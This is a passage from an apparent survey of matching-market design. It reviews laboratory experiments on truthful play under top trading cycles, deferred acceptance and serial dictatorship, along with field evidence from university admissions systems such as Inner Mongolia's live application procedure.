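Passing is obviously dominant in these cases, yet subjects passed no more reliably than they submitted honest rankings, and significantly less reliably than they picked honestly in the PAO treatment. Bó and Hakimov take this as support for Pycia and Troyan's stricter standard, under which agents need no foresight. The comparison is slightly biased against the OSP procedure, because the 56% covers only subjects whose favourite belonged to somebody else, while the PAO average also includes subjects who could have their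 favourite at once. A fairer comparison would use subjects in the same position under both procedures.

### Why more truthful play did not improve assignments

The average rank of the objects subjects received shows a different pattern. A rank of 1 means the favourite, so lower is better.

| Rule | Direct | PAO | OSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, cyclic priorities | 2.87 | 2.58 | – |
| TTC, acyclic priorities | 2.43 | 2.19 | 2.34 |
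| Serial dictatorship | 2.49 | 2.35 | 2.37 |

PAO did significantly better than Direct in all three rows. OSP did significantly better than Direct only under serial dictatorship, and it never did significantly better than PAO, even where far more of its subjects were truthful.

One reason is that mistakes have only a small effect on the average rank. If all eight subjects had the same ranking, one would get her first choice, one her second, and so on, for an average of 4.5 however the objects were distributed. A subject who mistakenly passed up a good object would only improve someone else's result. When tastes differ, some allocations are better than others, but preferences in this experiment were correlated, so a mistake that hurt one subject often helped another.

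The other reason is that a mistake under OSP is more likely to change which object a subject gets. Suppose a subject in a serial dictatorship ranks the objects a, b, c, and agents ahead of her are going to take a. If she puts b first on her list, or picks it first in a PAO mechanism, she gets b, the same object she would get by being truthful. Under OSP, subjects take turns, so she chooses after a is gone, and she gets a worse object if she takes anything other than b.

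We can roughly estimate how many mistakes were harmless by comparing how often groups reached the allocation that the rule selects for their true preferences with the chance that all eight members were truthful. If subjects made mistakes independently, that chance would be the truthful share raised to the eighth power.

| Procedure | Truthful subjects | All eight truthful, if independent | Groups with the correct allocation |
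|---|---|---|---|
| TTC acyclic, Direct | 56% | 1% | 22.6% |
| TTC acyclic, PAO | 67% | 4% | 26.2% |
| TTC acyclic, OSP | 77% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Serial dictatorship, Direct | 72% | 7% | 38.1% |
| Serial dictatorship, PAO | 75% | 10% | 50% |
| Serial dictatorship, OSP | 98% | 85% | 83% |

In the Direct and PAO treatments, groups reached the correct allocation far more often than they could have if every mistake had mattered. In the OSP treatment, they reached it about as often as they would have if every mistake had mattered. So OSP TTC had the most truthful subjects of the three versions but the fewest correct allocations. Under TTC with cyclic priorities, only 5.9% of groups reached the correct allocation in either Direct or PAO.

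Bó and Hakimov also estimated how much subjects lost by deviating, by comparing truthful and untruthful subjects who had the same role in the same round. Under serial dictatorship, the average cost was €2.53 in Direct, €1.55 in PAO and €6.01 in OSP. The low cost in PAO helps explain why it beat Direct on average rank without being significantly more truthful. A subject in PAO who loses her pick sees which objects are left and can return to a better one she had wrongly passed over, while a subject in Direct can't revise her list.

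An organiser who wants people to understand their situation and act on it would prefer OSP serial dictatorship, where almost everyone chose correctly. The case is less clear for TTC, because a procedure in which a third of participants deviate, mostly without consequences, may be better than one in which a quarter deviate and nearly all of them change the allocation.

### What counts as an honest list

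The truthful shares above put lists at a disadvantage. A subject who gets her second choice in a PAO mechanism makes two picks, and only those have to be truthful. With a list, she also has to rank the other six objects correctly, although their order does not affect what she gets. A subject who orders her lower choices at random would look untruthful in Direct and truthful in PAO.

Bó and Hakimov checked this with two other measures, which counted a TTC list as truthful if it was correct down to a certain object. In the first, this was the subject's guaranteed object, which she could always secure through her priority. In the second, it was the object she received. Under cyclic priorities, PAO remained significantly more truthful on both measures. Under acyclic priorities, the difference held on the first measure but not the second. The result for TTC with cyclic priorities is therefore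 the most secure, and it is also the only one that doesn't depend on the order of the rounds.

The choice of measure matters even more in an experiment on DA. In *Static versus dynamic deferred acceptance in school choice*, Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz (2019) compared submitting ranked lists with applying to one school at a time. They split 192 students equally between four treatments, two of which used the usual version of DA, in which students apply to schools. Each subject was in a fixed group of four, with four schools of one seat each. She earned €24, €20, €16 or €12 depending on the rank of her school, and €7 if she had none. Everybody knew all the preferences and priorities. The groups played four different markets, six times each.

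Overall, 47% of lists were fully honest, compared with 55% of application sequences. But Klijn and colleagues also calculated how many lists were honest down to the school the student would get under deferred acceptance (DA) if everyone told the truth.

| Market | Whole list honest | List honest down to the DA school | Applications honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 51% | 52% |
| 2 | 49% | 62% | 63% |
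| 3 | 47% | 64% | 63% |
| 4 | 52% | 55% | 43% |

On the more comparable measure, the advantage of applying to one school at a time disappears in the first three markets, and lists do better in the fourth. In market 4, all students have the same ranking, so honest students make ten applications in total and have more chances to make a visible mistake. In market 1, every student has a different favourite and would get it with a single honest application.

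The outcomes nevertheless favoured the sequential version. Groups reached a stable matching, one without justified envy or a wasted seat, 77% of the time when they applied step by step and 64% of the time when they submitted lists. The difference was significant only in the fourth market. Payoffs averaged €20.07 in the sequential version and €19.47 with lists, and the difference was significant in the first two markets.

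This may be because subjects made different mistakes with the two methods. They put their second choice ahead of their favourite about equally often, 34% of the time with lists and 33% with applications. But they put their third choice ahead of their favourite 25% of the time with lists and only 14% with applications. Picking reduced some of the larger departures from the true order, but it doesn't seem to have made subjects less reluctant to try for their favourite.

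### A larger market with uncertain priorities

Bó and Hakimov (2020), in *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance*, found a clearer advantage for applying step by step. Their markets had eight students and eight universities, and subjects were uncertain about the priorities. They played 20 rounds, each with a new market, in one of three treatments:

- In standard DA, subjects submitted lists.
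- In the iterative version without cutoffs, they applied to one university at a time and learned only whether it had rejected them.
- In the iterative version with cutoffs, each university also announced the lowest grade among the students it was holding, and a rejected student could apply only where her grade was above the cutoff.

Honest play was most common when agents applied to one option at a time with cutoffs, less common when they did so without cutoffs, and least common when they submitted ranked lists. All three differences were significant, and both iterative versions led to stable outcomes significantly more often than lists did. Most of the improvement in honesty came from replacing lists with single applications, and cutoffs added a small amount.

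The version with cutoffs closely matches the canonical PAO menus for DA, and the one without them matches the longer menus that drop only past picks. The experiment gives a practical reason to prefer the shorter menus, since subjects who had been rejected and could see the cutoffs almost always chose truthfully next.

Bó and Hakimov suggest two reasons why their results differ from those of Klijn and colleagues. With eight universities instead of four, lists are harder to get right, and subjects in the iterative versions see more of the procedure in each round. Subjects can also learn more from a rejection when priorities are uncertain. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell which matters more.

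### Taking turns or submitting a list

The evidence for serial dictatorship is more uniform. In Li's experiment, 144 students at Ohio State University played in groups of four for four money prizes worth between $0 and $1.25. Everybody saw the values, so all four subjects wanted the prizes in the same order. In the ranking version, they submitted ranked lists and a priority score determined who came first, while in the OSP version they took turns picking.

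Over ten rounds, 36% of the games with lists ended in an allocation other than the one that honest play would produce, compared with 7% of the games in which subjects took turns. With lists, the share of wrong outcomes fell from 43% in the first five rounds to 29% in the last five, although the change was not statistically significant. When subjects took turns, the share went from 8% to 7%.

These figures are for whole games, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of truthful subjects in Berlin. In Li's experiment, 29% of the lists contained an error. If errors were independent, about three quarters of the groups would have had at least one wrong list. Only half that many ended in a wrong allocation, so here too many mistakes on lists were harmless.

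Li later repeated the comparison with 404 new subjects, who played once for prizes of up to $15. The share of wrong outcomes was 40% with lists and 8% with turns, almost the same as before. A third of the lists contained an error, and subjects who submitted such a list lost $2.30 on average. So the difference doesn't depend on tiny payments or on boredom over many rounds.

In these experiments, a subject who takes turns doesn't have to think about what others might do, and she also has a shorter task. Hakimov and Khanna (2026), in *Complexity Beyond Incentives*, tried to separate these two effects. They recruited 810 students at Wuhan University and assigned 162 to each of five treatments. The groups were large, with 27 students and 27 university programmes. Each programme combined one of three universities, one of three subjects and one of three levels of tuition.

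Most matching experiments show subjects a table that lists their payoffs in order, so an honest list is simply a copy of the table. Hakimov and Khanna instead gave each subject a formula for scoring programmes:

score = aU + bF − cT,

where U stands for the prestige of the university, F for the field of study and T for tuition. In the simplest version, the coefficients a, b and c were roughly 100, 10 and 1, so a subject could sort by university first, then by field, then by tuition. In the second version, all three coefficients were between 30 and 40, and she had to weigh the attributes against each other. The third added a term that made the effect of tuition depend on the university. A calculator was available on the screen.

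In one treatment, subjects ranked all 27 programmes without any allocation, and their pay depended only on how closely the ranking matched the formula. This measures how difficult the ranking itself is. Hakimov and Khanna then asked how often a subject's choice or list would give her the best programme still available at her turn.

| Task | All formulas | Sort by university first | Weigh three attributes | Tuition effect depends on university |
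|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank everything, paid for accuracy | 77% | 92% | 68% | 70% |
| Rank everything for serial dictatorship | 56% | 64% | 50% | 54% |
| Take turns and choose one | 84% | 92% | 86% | 75% |

Lists and turns differ by 28.5 percentage points. About 7.5 of those points separate turns from the pure ranking task, and the other 21 separate the ranking task from serial dictatorship with lists. Both differences are significant. Ranking is therefore hard in itself, but most of the gap appears only when the ranking determines an allocation. Hakimov and Khanna attribute this larger part to misunderstood incentives and related motives, such as fear of disappointment.

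It may also include a difference in effort. When pay depends on accuracy, every pair of programmes in the ranking affects a subject's earnings, though reversing one pair costs only about 0.46 yuan. In serial dictatorship, missing the best available programme usually costs at least 5 yuan, but only one place on the list will matter, and the subject doesn't know which. She may understand these incentives and reasonably respond by not calculating 27 scores. Subjects with middling exam marks, who had the least idea which part of their list would matter, were less accurate than those with very high or very low marks.

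Reducing the number of entries on a form is evidently not enough to make a procedure simple. Two further treatments tested this by having subjects rank universities, fields and tuition levels separately instead of ranking 27 programmes. A computer then combined the answers. In one treatment, subjects could also give weights to the three attributes. Accuracy fell to 48% without weights and 50% with them. Some loss was inevitable because such a form can't express every preference. But even when subjects only had to sort by university, then field, then tuition, the form without weights did no better than a full list, and the one with weights did significantly worse.

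### Which explanation fits

Li's explanation is that people struggle to reason case by case about what others might do. This fits serial dictatorship, where taking turns makes such reasoning unnecessary and almost everyone is honest. It doesn't explain why picking beats ranking under TTC with cyclic priorities or in the larger DA experiment, because honest picking isn't obviously dominant in either. It also doesn't explain why subjects find passing so much harder than clinching, since both are obviously dominant.

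Bó and Hakimov conjecture instead that people do well when honest play consists of picking a favourite from a menu. That would explain the TTC results and the good performance of sequential DA, but the serial dictatorship results are a problem for it. Subjects picked from menus in both the PAO and OSP treatments, yet 75% were truthful under PAO and 98% under OSP. The main difference is that a PAO pick can be refused, so a subject may pick something safer to avoid refusal.

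Bó and Hakimov observed this behaviour in their DA experiment, where the typical dishonest subject skipped universities that she expected to reject her. If she submits a list, she may never learn whether this was wise. If she applies step by step, a rejection from a university she thought was safe shows her at once that her plan has failed, and she may switch to honest applications. On this account, feedback makes subjects more honest, and it should do so even where honesty has weaker theoretical support.

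Their data on DA support this, but the evidence from TTC is less favourable. If subjects learned from rejections, honest picking might become more common over the rounds. In the Berlin experiment, the number of rounds played had no significant effect on truthfulness under TTC in either the Direct or the PAO treatment. Truthfulness jumped between rounds 7 and 8, when the priorities became acyclic, which suggests that subjects responded to the easier priorities. Feedback could still help subjects within a round, even if the benefit doesn't carry over to later rounds. Klijn and colleagues found some learning over time when students applied step by step.

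Li also ran a more direct test, comparing sealed-bid second-price auctions with ascending ones, where honest bidding is obviously dominant. In the first five rounds, the second-highest bid was off by $8.04 on average with sealed bids and by $3.19 with a rising price. But the two formats differ in more than obviousness, because bidders in an ascending auction also watch the price move and see how many others remain.

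Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these elements by adding formats between the two extremes, with about 70 subjects in each. In one, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising price determine the result, without being able to act. In another, they bid live but couldn't see when others dropped out. After the first few rounds, watching the clock accounted for about half of the improvement over ordinary sealed bids, and information about who had dropped out accounted for almost 40%. Live bidding, the element that makes honesty obviously dominant, accounted for 12%, which was not statistically significant. Bó and Hakimov cite this work as a challenge to Li's interpretation.

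Obviousness explained behavior somewhat better in the first rounds, when both live formats led to smaller mistakes than the sealed-bid ones. This advantage disappeared quickly, and it was absent from the start in a set of unfamiliar auctions that subjects played later. The result weakens the case that OSP procedures work because they are obviously strategy-proof, but not the observation that they work.

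The same test would be useful in object allocation. Subjects would submit full lists and then watch the computer apply for one object after another. If they became as honest as subjects who pick for themselves, the benefit of picking would come from seeing the procedure at work, and organisers could keep the convenience of lists. The analogy with auctions is imperfect, because a bidder who watches a clock sees that an excessive bid may win at a loss, while a student who never lists her favourite school doesn't see whether it would have admitted her.

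Better explanations might achieve some of the same effect. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment on how well participants understand DA and its strategy-proofness when these are explained in different ways. According to Hakimov and Khanna, earlier studies have found that explanations can significantly affect behaviour, particularly if they emphasise that honesty is safe. Li's instructions deliberately gave no advice on how to play, so the difference he found applies to people who have to work out the right strategy themselves. It might be smaller among applicants who have received clear advice.

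### Disappointment as a reason to misreport

Some dishonest rankings may not be mistakes, although all these explanations treat them that way. A student may prefer not to put a school that is unlikely to admit her first, because she would get her hopes up and then be disappointed if it turned her down.

Suppose she values her favourite school at 10 and a safe one at 6, and an honest list gives her a 20% chance of the favourite. In money terms, honesty is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, which beats 6. But suppose she also cares how the result compares with her expectations, and losses weigh three times as much as gains. If she gets the favourite, she gains 4 relative to the 80% chance that she expected the safe school, which is worth 3.2. If she gets the safe school, she loses 4 relative to the 20% chance of the favourite, and that counts as 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The average effect is

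0.2 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = −1.28.

Honesty now gives her only 5.52, so she does better to leave out her favourite and expect the safe school from the start. If her chance of getting the favourite is 60%, the same calculation gives 6.48, and honesty is the better choice again. Strategy-proofness doesn't rule out leaving out the favourite, because it compares only the objects that agents receive.

Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues, in *Deferred Acceptance with News Utility*, tested one such theory, based on disappointment, in two experiments with 500 participants in total. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of DA, which differed in whether participants submitted lists or chose step by step, and in whether students applied or schools made offers. Each participant played ten simulated school assignments in a large market. Standard theory predicts the same straightforward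 behaviour in every case, but the results followed the disappointment theory's prediction of large differences between the versions and between the assignment problems.

Disappointment can't easily explain why picking should be better than ranking when students apply, because a student who picks her favourite and is rejected is just as disappointed as one who ranks it first and is rejected. Disappointment does explain why receiving offers might be easier. A student comparing two offers already has both, so she can choose the better one without risking rejection.

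The other two treatments of Klijn and colleagues, which used a version of DA where schools make the offers and students hold the best one, are consistent with this. Students reversed the order of two schools in about 20% of comparisons when they submitted lists, but in only 1.4% when they received actual offers. Those who received offers also turned down poor ones in the hope of better ones, which can be optimal because this rule isn't strategy-proof for students. Their groups reached stable matchings 90% of the time, the highest rate of the four treatments. However, students would also make fewer reversals if they simply found real offers easier to compare, without any aversion to disappointment, so these data don't show which explanation is right.

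If subjects try to avoid disappointment, the share who play truthfully is a poor measure of how well they understand a procedure. A subject may know that honesty gives her the best chance of getting what she wants and still prefer not to try for it. Reminding her that the rule is strategy-proof wouldn't change her mind.

### What assigned payoffs leave out

When an experimenter assigns payoffs, both the experimenter and the subject know the subject's preferences. Real applicants often have to find out what they want by visiting schools or reading about courses, which takes time. Hakimov and Khanna's formulas make subjects work out their rankings, but the screen shows everything they need to do so correctly.

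Hakimov and Khanna report that Hakimov, Kübler and Pan, in *Costly information acquisition in centralized matching markets* (2023), found that serial dictatorship with turns makes it easier for people to learn about their preferences. An applicant who knows what is left needn't investigate programmes that are already taken. A PAO mechanism helps less at the start, since everyone makes a first pick from a full menu, but an applicant who loses her pick can concentrate on a smaller set.

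The experiments may also overstate how common honesty is elsewhere. Pablo Guillen and Róbert Veszteg have warned that subjects may report truthfully because they think the experimenter expects it, especially if they only have to copy a table. This should affect lists more than picks, so the true advantage of picking could be larger than measured. On the other hand, a laboratory session lasts about two hours and nobody leaves halfway through. Outside the laboratory, people who must respond repeatedly over days or weeks have many more chances to miss a deadline.

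The experiments are also limited by their small stakes. Li's result held when he multiplied the prizes by twelve, but even then a subject could win no more than $15. A family choosing a school has more reason to think carefully and to fear a rejection. It can also ask for advice from people who may or may not understand the procedure.

Finally, these experiments provide little evidence about the reactions that stop honest picking from being a dominant strategy. In the Berlin experiment, subjects learned which object they had received but not what the others got. Because preferences changed each round, they also couldn't recognise anyone from earlier play. A subject could hardly have punished another for being honest. We therefore can't infer from the results whether people who know each other and can see each other's picks would be equally honest.

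## Evidence from school and university admissions

Several large admissions systems let applicants respond to what happens during the process instead of submitting a single list at the start, but none of the best-known ones is a PAO mechanism. Some let applicants switch without having been rejected, some close before the picks have settled, and in others the universities make the offers. Because of these differences, truthful picking may no longer be an equilibrium.

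### How the systems work

From 2006 to 2024, university admissions in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia came fairly close to having students pick one option at a time. *Time-constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions* (Chen, Pereyra and Zhu, 2025) describes the procedure for the top group of universities. Each student named one university and ranked up to six of its programmes. She could immediately see her rank among the university's applicants and whether she was within its quota. Every hour, the authorities also published a list of each university's applicants and its cutoff, which was the lowest score it was currently accepting.

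Students could switch universities at any time, even if their current choice would have admitted them. The authorities divided students into bands of 30 exam points and closed applications for the top band first, then for each lower band an hour after the one above it.

The next table compares this with four other systems, as researchers have described them.

| System | What applicants do | What they see | Can they revise? | Time allowed |
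|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia, 2006–2024 | Name one university | Cutoffs, own rank, other applicants | Yes, until their band closes | 11 hours |
| Brazil (SISU) | Name up to two programmes | Cutoffs, updated daily | Yes, freely | 5 days |
| Germany | Apply, then receive offers | Own rank at each university | They can hold offers and wait | 31 days |
| France, since 2018 | Apply, then receive offers | Offers and waiting lists | They can hold one offer and wait | 1 to 5 days per reply |
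| Wake County, US | Rank schools | Number of first choices for each school | Yes, freely | 2 weeks |

In Tunisia, students apply in groups, starting with those who have the highest exam scores. Each student submits a ranked list of limited length, and later groups know which places are left. According to Chen and colleagues, Margaux Luflade found in 2018 that this information can make DA with short lists work about as well as DA with unlimited lists.

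Three of these systems fall outside the equilibrium theorem for reasons unrelated to timing. In Germany and France, universities make the offers, and that version of DA isn't strategy-proof for students. Wake County used the Boston rule after its two weeks of revisions. In the three-agent example, where agent 1 wants b and the other two want a, agent 2 would see from the published totals that only one person has put b first, which would steer her towards the false report that benefits her under this rule. Under DA, the same information might reassure an honest applicant. Chen and colleagues report that Umut Dur, Robert Hammond and Thayer Morrill found that sophisticated students in Wake County were at higher-performing schools.

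Brazil and Inner Mongolia are the more useful comparisons, because their applicants picked options and the universities held the best candidates, as in DA.

### Closing before the picks have settled

A stepwise procedure can take a long time because applicants wait for one another. Bó and Hakimov note that applicants in France have five days to answer an offer at the start of the procedure and one day towards the end. If 20 people in turn each take five days to decline the same place, it stays unused for 100 days, compared with 20 days under a one-day limit. Mackenzie and Zhou note that offers made by telephone caused similar bottlenecks in the market for clinical psychologists.

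Organisers therefore set a closing time, but closing early can change the allocation. Suppose DA stops after two rounds in the three-agent example. Agent 2 fails to get a in round 1 and takes b from agent 1 in round 2. Agent 1 then has no time to try her second choice, a, and ends up with nothing. Agent 3 keeps a, even though agent 1 has the highest priority for it.

If agent 1 expects this, she should pick object a in the first round, so honest picking is no longer an equilibrium. The theorem's proof depends on every run ending in the allocation the rule selects for some set of rankings, but this run ends before reaching such an allocation.

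Chen and colleagues study such deadlines in a model where one exam score determines priority everywhere. They assume that students pick straightforwardly, although the deadline may give them reasons not to. They prove that if a student does better than she would under DA, some student with a higher score gets no place.

In their example, four students compete for four single places, each ranking of the places is equally likely, and the procedure stops after two rounds. The third-ranked student then has a 9% chance of getting no place, and the fourth-ranked student a 29% chance. Under DA, both would always get a place. But the fourth-ranked student's chance of getting her favourite rises from 25% under DA to 27%, because the procedure sometimes stops before a higher-ranked student can claim it. If all four students rank the places the same way, the bottom two never get a place in two rounds.

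The time students need depends on how often they can revise their choices. Gong and Liang (2025), in *A Dynamic Matching Mechanism for College Admissions*, prove that a system like Inner Mongolia's reaches a stable and efficient matching with probability arbitrarily close to one if students are rational and have enough chances to revise. In their model, these chances come at random, so a student who gets one every ten minutes on average has a 61% probability of getting none in the last five minutes. Even a window of several hours can therefore produce a poor matching if many students change their choices near the end.

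Closing in stages reduces this problem. Once the top band has closed, nobody in it can displace a student in a lower band. If each band contained a single student, the procedure would be a serial dictatorship, in which students choose in turn. But the bands were large, and everyone in a band had the same closing time. In 2018, the top band in the science track contained about 200 students, and the band from 490 to 519 points contained about 5,000.

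Bó and Hakimov propose a different remedy, in which students submit a ranked list at the end and a computer completes DA. In the example, agent 1 would still lose b in round 2, but the computer would then apply to a for her. Honest play remains an equilibrium as long as students can switch only after a refusal, because a student's picks and her final list still amount to one ranking. Chen and colleagues object that applicants would no longer see how the last steps were decided.

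### Free switching and late applications

In Brazil and Inner Mongolia, applicants could leave a university that would have admitted them and return to one that had rejected them. Their picks therefore may not fit any single ranking, so the argument that deviating is equivalent to reporting a false ranking no longer works. Only the last choice counts, so an applicant can use her earlier choices to influence others without hurting her own chances.

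Suppose a top scorer wants to attend university z, where she is certain of a place. She instead applies to university x, which has only one place, and stays there for most of the application period. A student with a middling score sees that he can't get into x and settles for y. Just before applications close, the top scorer switches to z, and the place at x goes to her low-scoring friend, who had applied there and waited. The middling student has a higher score than the friend but no time to switch back to x.

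This trick wouldn't work in a PAO mechanism. The top scorer would keep x because nobody has a better claim to it, and she would lose z. It also wouldn't work in Inner Mongolia if she belonged to a higher band than the middling student. Her choice would become final at least an hour before the middling student's, so the middling student could see the cutoff fall and move back. The trick could still work within a band, or in a system that closes for everybody at once.

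Waiting can also help an applicant directly. In the three-agent example, agent 3's honest application sets off a chain of refusals that makes her lose a, her favourite. Suppose she instead holds c until the last moment, while agent 1 holds b and agent 2 holds a, and then switches to a. She displaces agent 2, who has no time to react, and she keeps a.

The chain comes back to agent 3 only because the objects have different priorities. Chen and colleagues argue that late applications of this kind couldn't benefit applicants in Inner Mongolia, where all universities used the same exam scores, and they report that Gong and Liang found none in a laboratory version of the procedure. Brazil's system is more vulnerable to them because its programmes can give different weights to the sections of the national exam.

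### What the 2018 applications show

Chen and colleagues collected the hourly lists that Inner Mongolia published in 2018 for the top group of universities. The lists contained no names or identification numbers, so the researchers linked entries from one hour to the next by four characteristics, including exam score, gender and ethnicity. When several entries matched, they assumed that the student had not moved. Their counts therefore probably understate how often students moved. The counts also miss any changes made and reversed within an hour.

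| | Science and technology | Social science and humanities |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 21,107 | 6,089 |
| Ended with a place | 89% | 83% |
| Changed university or programme choices in the final round | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Changed in the final round and were refused | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| Ended without a place, but met the final cutoff of a university they had applied to earlier | 5.5% | 5.3% |

Around half of the students were still changing their choices in the final round, which suggests that the choices had not settled. However, late changes were not clearly harmful. Among science students, 12% of those who changed in the final round were refused a place, compared with 11% overall. In the humanities, both figures were about 17%.

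The last row is the main evidence that the outcome was unstable. More than 5% of students had no place even though a university they had once chosen was admitting people with the same or a lower score. Chen and colleagues attribute this to lack of time and think the figure understates the problem.

This measure misses some students harmed by the deadline. It wouldn't count agent 1 in the example, because she had never applied to a before time ran out. But free switching explains the cases it does count at least as much as the deadline does. If everybody moved only after a refusal, cutoffs could never fall, and a student refused by a university could never meet its final cutoff. So unless the linking method mistook one student for another, each student in the last row either left a university that would have kept her or was refused by one whose cutoff later fell because others left. A longer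 window would have given these students time to go back, but they wouldn't have needed it if the rules had barred students from leaving a university that hadn't refused them.

The figures also don't measure how much these students lost. Those without a place could still apply to the next group of universities, and some earlier choices may have been placeholders, since students had to enter a choice within the first two hours to remain eligible.

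### Why field data rarely reveal honest picking

Outside the laboratory, an admissions office sees applicants' choices but not their preferences. The picks in a PAO mechanism always fit some ranking, so even a complete record of them cannot prove that an applicant was dishonest. For example, a student who skips her favourite university because she expects a refusal looks the same in the record as a student who never wanted to go there.

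Free switching makes preferences even harder to infer, because a student who moves from one university to another without having been refused may prefer the second or may be looking for a safer place. Researchers often infer preferences from choices by assuming that applicants play an equilibrium, but Chen and colleagues decided against this because straightforward play may not be an equilibrium when time is short. They also doubt that students have a complete ranking in mind, since a student needs only one final choice that is both attractive and within reach.

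The indirect evidence is compatible with mostly honest play. After each band closed, the share of students in the next band who held a place rose sharply. This would happen if refused students moved to the best university they could still get, but also if they moved to a safe one. In Chen and colleagues' survey on application day in 2022, over 50% of students said they intended to play straightforwardly, and over 85% said they applied to their favourite among the universities that would admit them. Another 14% said they chose somewhere they were confident of getting in. A student who skips universities she considers hopeless could truthfully give both of the first two answers.

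A few choices are mistakes whatever the applicant's tastes. Ran Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó studied Hungarian applicants who asked for a place with tuition fees but not for the same place free of charge. This kind of comparison can reveal mistakes in lists and could do the same for picks, but only where two options differ in something that everyone values the same way.

### Learning what one wants

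*Preference Discovery in University Admissions* (Grenet, He and Kübler, 2022) presents evidence from Germany that many applicants don't fully know their own preferences at the start. German universities make offers over several weeks, and a student can hold several offers while she waits. When an offer arrives depends partly on how quickly the university processes applications, which has little to do with how attractive the programme is, so the timing is close to random for the student.

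Grenet and colleagues used data from 2015 and 2016 to compare early offers with later ones. Students accepted early offers more often, although these were no more desirable and didn't expire. If students had fixed rankings of the programmes, the order of the offers should have made no difference. They argue that finding out about a programme takes effort, so students investigate the programmes that have already offered them a place and sometimes come to like them. Survey answers support this explanation. Rosmer (2024) reproduced the main results from the original data in *A Comment on "Preference Discovery in University Admissions"*.

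The finding means that an organiser can influence what people want by changing the order in which they receive information. Grenet and colleagues propose releasing early offers in batches, so that students know about several before they start investigating.

An applicant picking from menus may discover late that she prefers an option she passed over earlier. A PAO mechanism lets her leave her current pick for that option only if another applicant displaces her. Free switching creates problems for the theorem, but it gives her a chance to change her mind.

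### Checking a refusal

Inner Mongolia adopted its system mainly to make admissions more transparent. According to Chen and colleagues, parents used to press the admissions office for information about provisional results, and some used personal connections to get it. During the SARS outbreak in 2003, parents could no longer visit and had to ask online. The office realised that showing everyone the same information would be fairer and save a lot of work.

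Applicants have reason to want a way to check their results. Mackenzie and Zhou mention that Boston once miscalculated its school assignments because of a coding error. In *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Madhav Raghavan distinguish an applicant's doubt about whether the office calculated her own result correctly from her doubt about whether it used the announced procedure at all. They show that either published cutoffs or a suitable stepwise procedure can settle the first doubt, but that settling the second requires both.

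Cutoffs alone aren't enough. Suppose that agent 3 in the three-agent example wants c most, while agents 1 and 2 still want b and a. Under DA, everyone should get her favourite, but a dishonest organiser announces 1-a, 2-b, 3-c instead. Agents 1 and 2 each see that their favourite went to the other, who has higher priority for it. Neither can tell that anything is wrong, because each can suppose that the other got what she wanted.

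In *Transparent Matching Mechanisms*, Markus Möller studies when an organiser can deviate from the announced rule without agents detecting it. Suppose the announced rule is deferred acceptance (DA), and agents know only their own reports and the final allocation. They can detect any unstable allocation, but the organiser can sometimes choose a stable allocation other than the one DA would produce without being detected. Among strategy-proof rules that are stable or efficient, only dictatorships make every deviation detectable.

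Private picking doesn't solve the problem either, because the organiser could refuse both agents in the first round and tell each that the other had picked the same object. But if the organiser had to publish who held each object after every round, the list would have to show agent 2 as the holder of b, and agent 2 would know this was false because she had picked a.

Inner Mongolia's hourly lists made this sort of check possible but reduced applicants' privacy. They showed each applicant's scores, gender, ethnicity and choice of programmes, and Chen and colleagues could follow many individuals through the day without knowing their names. Public lists also let applicants react to one another's choices.

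### Inner Mongolia's return to lists

Inner Mongolia stopped using live applications in 2025. 环球网's *高考志愿新变化* (2025), a news report, links the change to a national exam reform that replaced the arts and science tracks with a wider choice of subjects. The decision is therefore not clear evidence that the live system had failed. However, Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kang, Chen and Deng, which found that the live system performed worse than the "parallel" lists used elsewhere in China because it produced more justified envy.

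The new system uses parallel lists for nearly all places. A plan by the regional education department, 内蒙古自治区教育厅 (2025), allowed 45 choices in each admissions batch. The official notice for 2026, reprinted in Baotou News' *最新！内蒙古2026年高考网报、录取安排* (2026), raises this to 60. Each choice is a group of programmes at one university, and students can name up to 12 programmes within it. A full list could therefore have 720 programmes, compared with one university and six programmes under the old system.

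For ordinary places, a computer goes through the students from the highest score to the lowest and sends each student's file to the first group on her list that still has room. This is close to serial dictatorship with ranked lists, so a student has little reason to put her choices in a false order, but she may have to choose strategically which groups to include because her list is limited. In the 2025 report, an admissions official advised students to spread their choices across ambitious, realistic and safe options.

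The procedure also departs from serial dictatorship in that the computer sends each file only once. If the university rejects the student, for instance because she doesn't meet a programme's requirements, she can't move on to her next choice in that batch and has to wait for leftover places. She might therefore do better to omit her favourite if she expects to be rejected. In a PAO mechanism, or under ordinary DA, she would lose nothing by trying her favourite first.

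The order of the batches creates a similar risk. A reminder from the examinations authority, reprinted by *Baotou News* as *内蒙古自治区2026年高考填报志愿提醒* (2026), warns that a student admitted to certain vocational colleges in an early batch loses any chance of an undergraduate place. Ranking honestly within each batch doesn't protect her from this. She also has to omit from the early batch any option she likes less than what she could get later.

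Students have much less to do on the day under the new system. In 2026, the main filing period ran from 30 June to 4 July, and students could edit an unconfirmed list as often as they liked. After confirming it, they could unlock it twice online and then only in person. If a student saved her list but forgot to confirm it, the list took effect automatically at the deadline. Under the old system, a student who stopped paying attention could be displaced within minutes and had no second choice on record.

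In exchange, students lost the live cutoffs and now have to estimate their chances from previous years. 刘 (2026) reports in *2026年内蒙古高考进入志愿填报阶段* that the region's online tool for this combines the 2025 admissions results with the places available in 2026.
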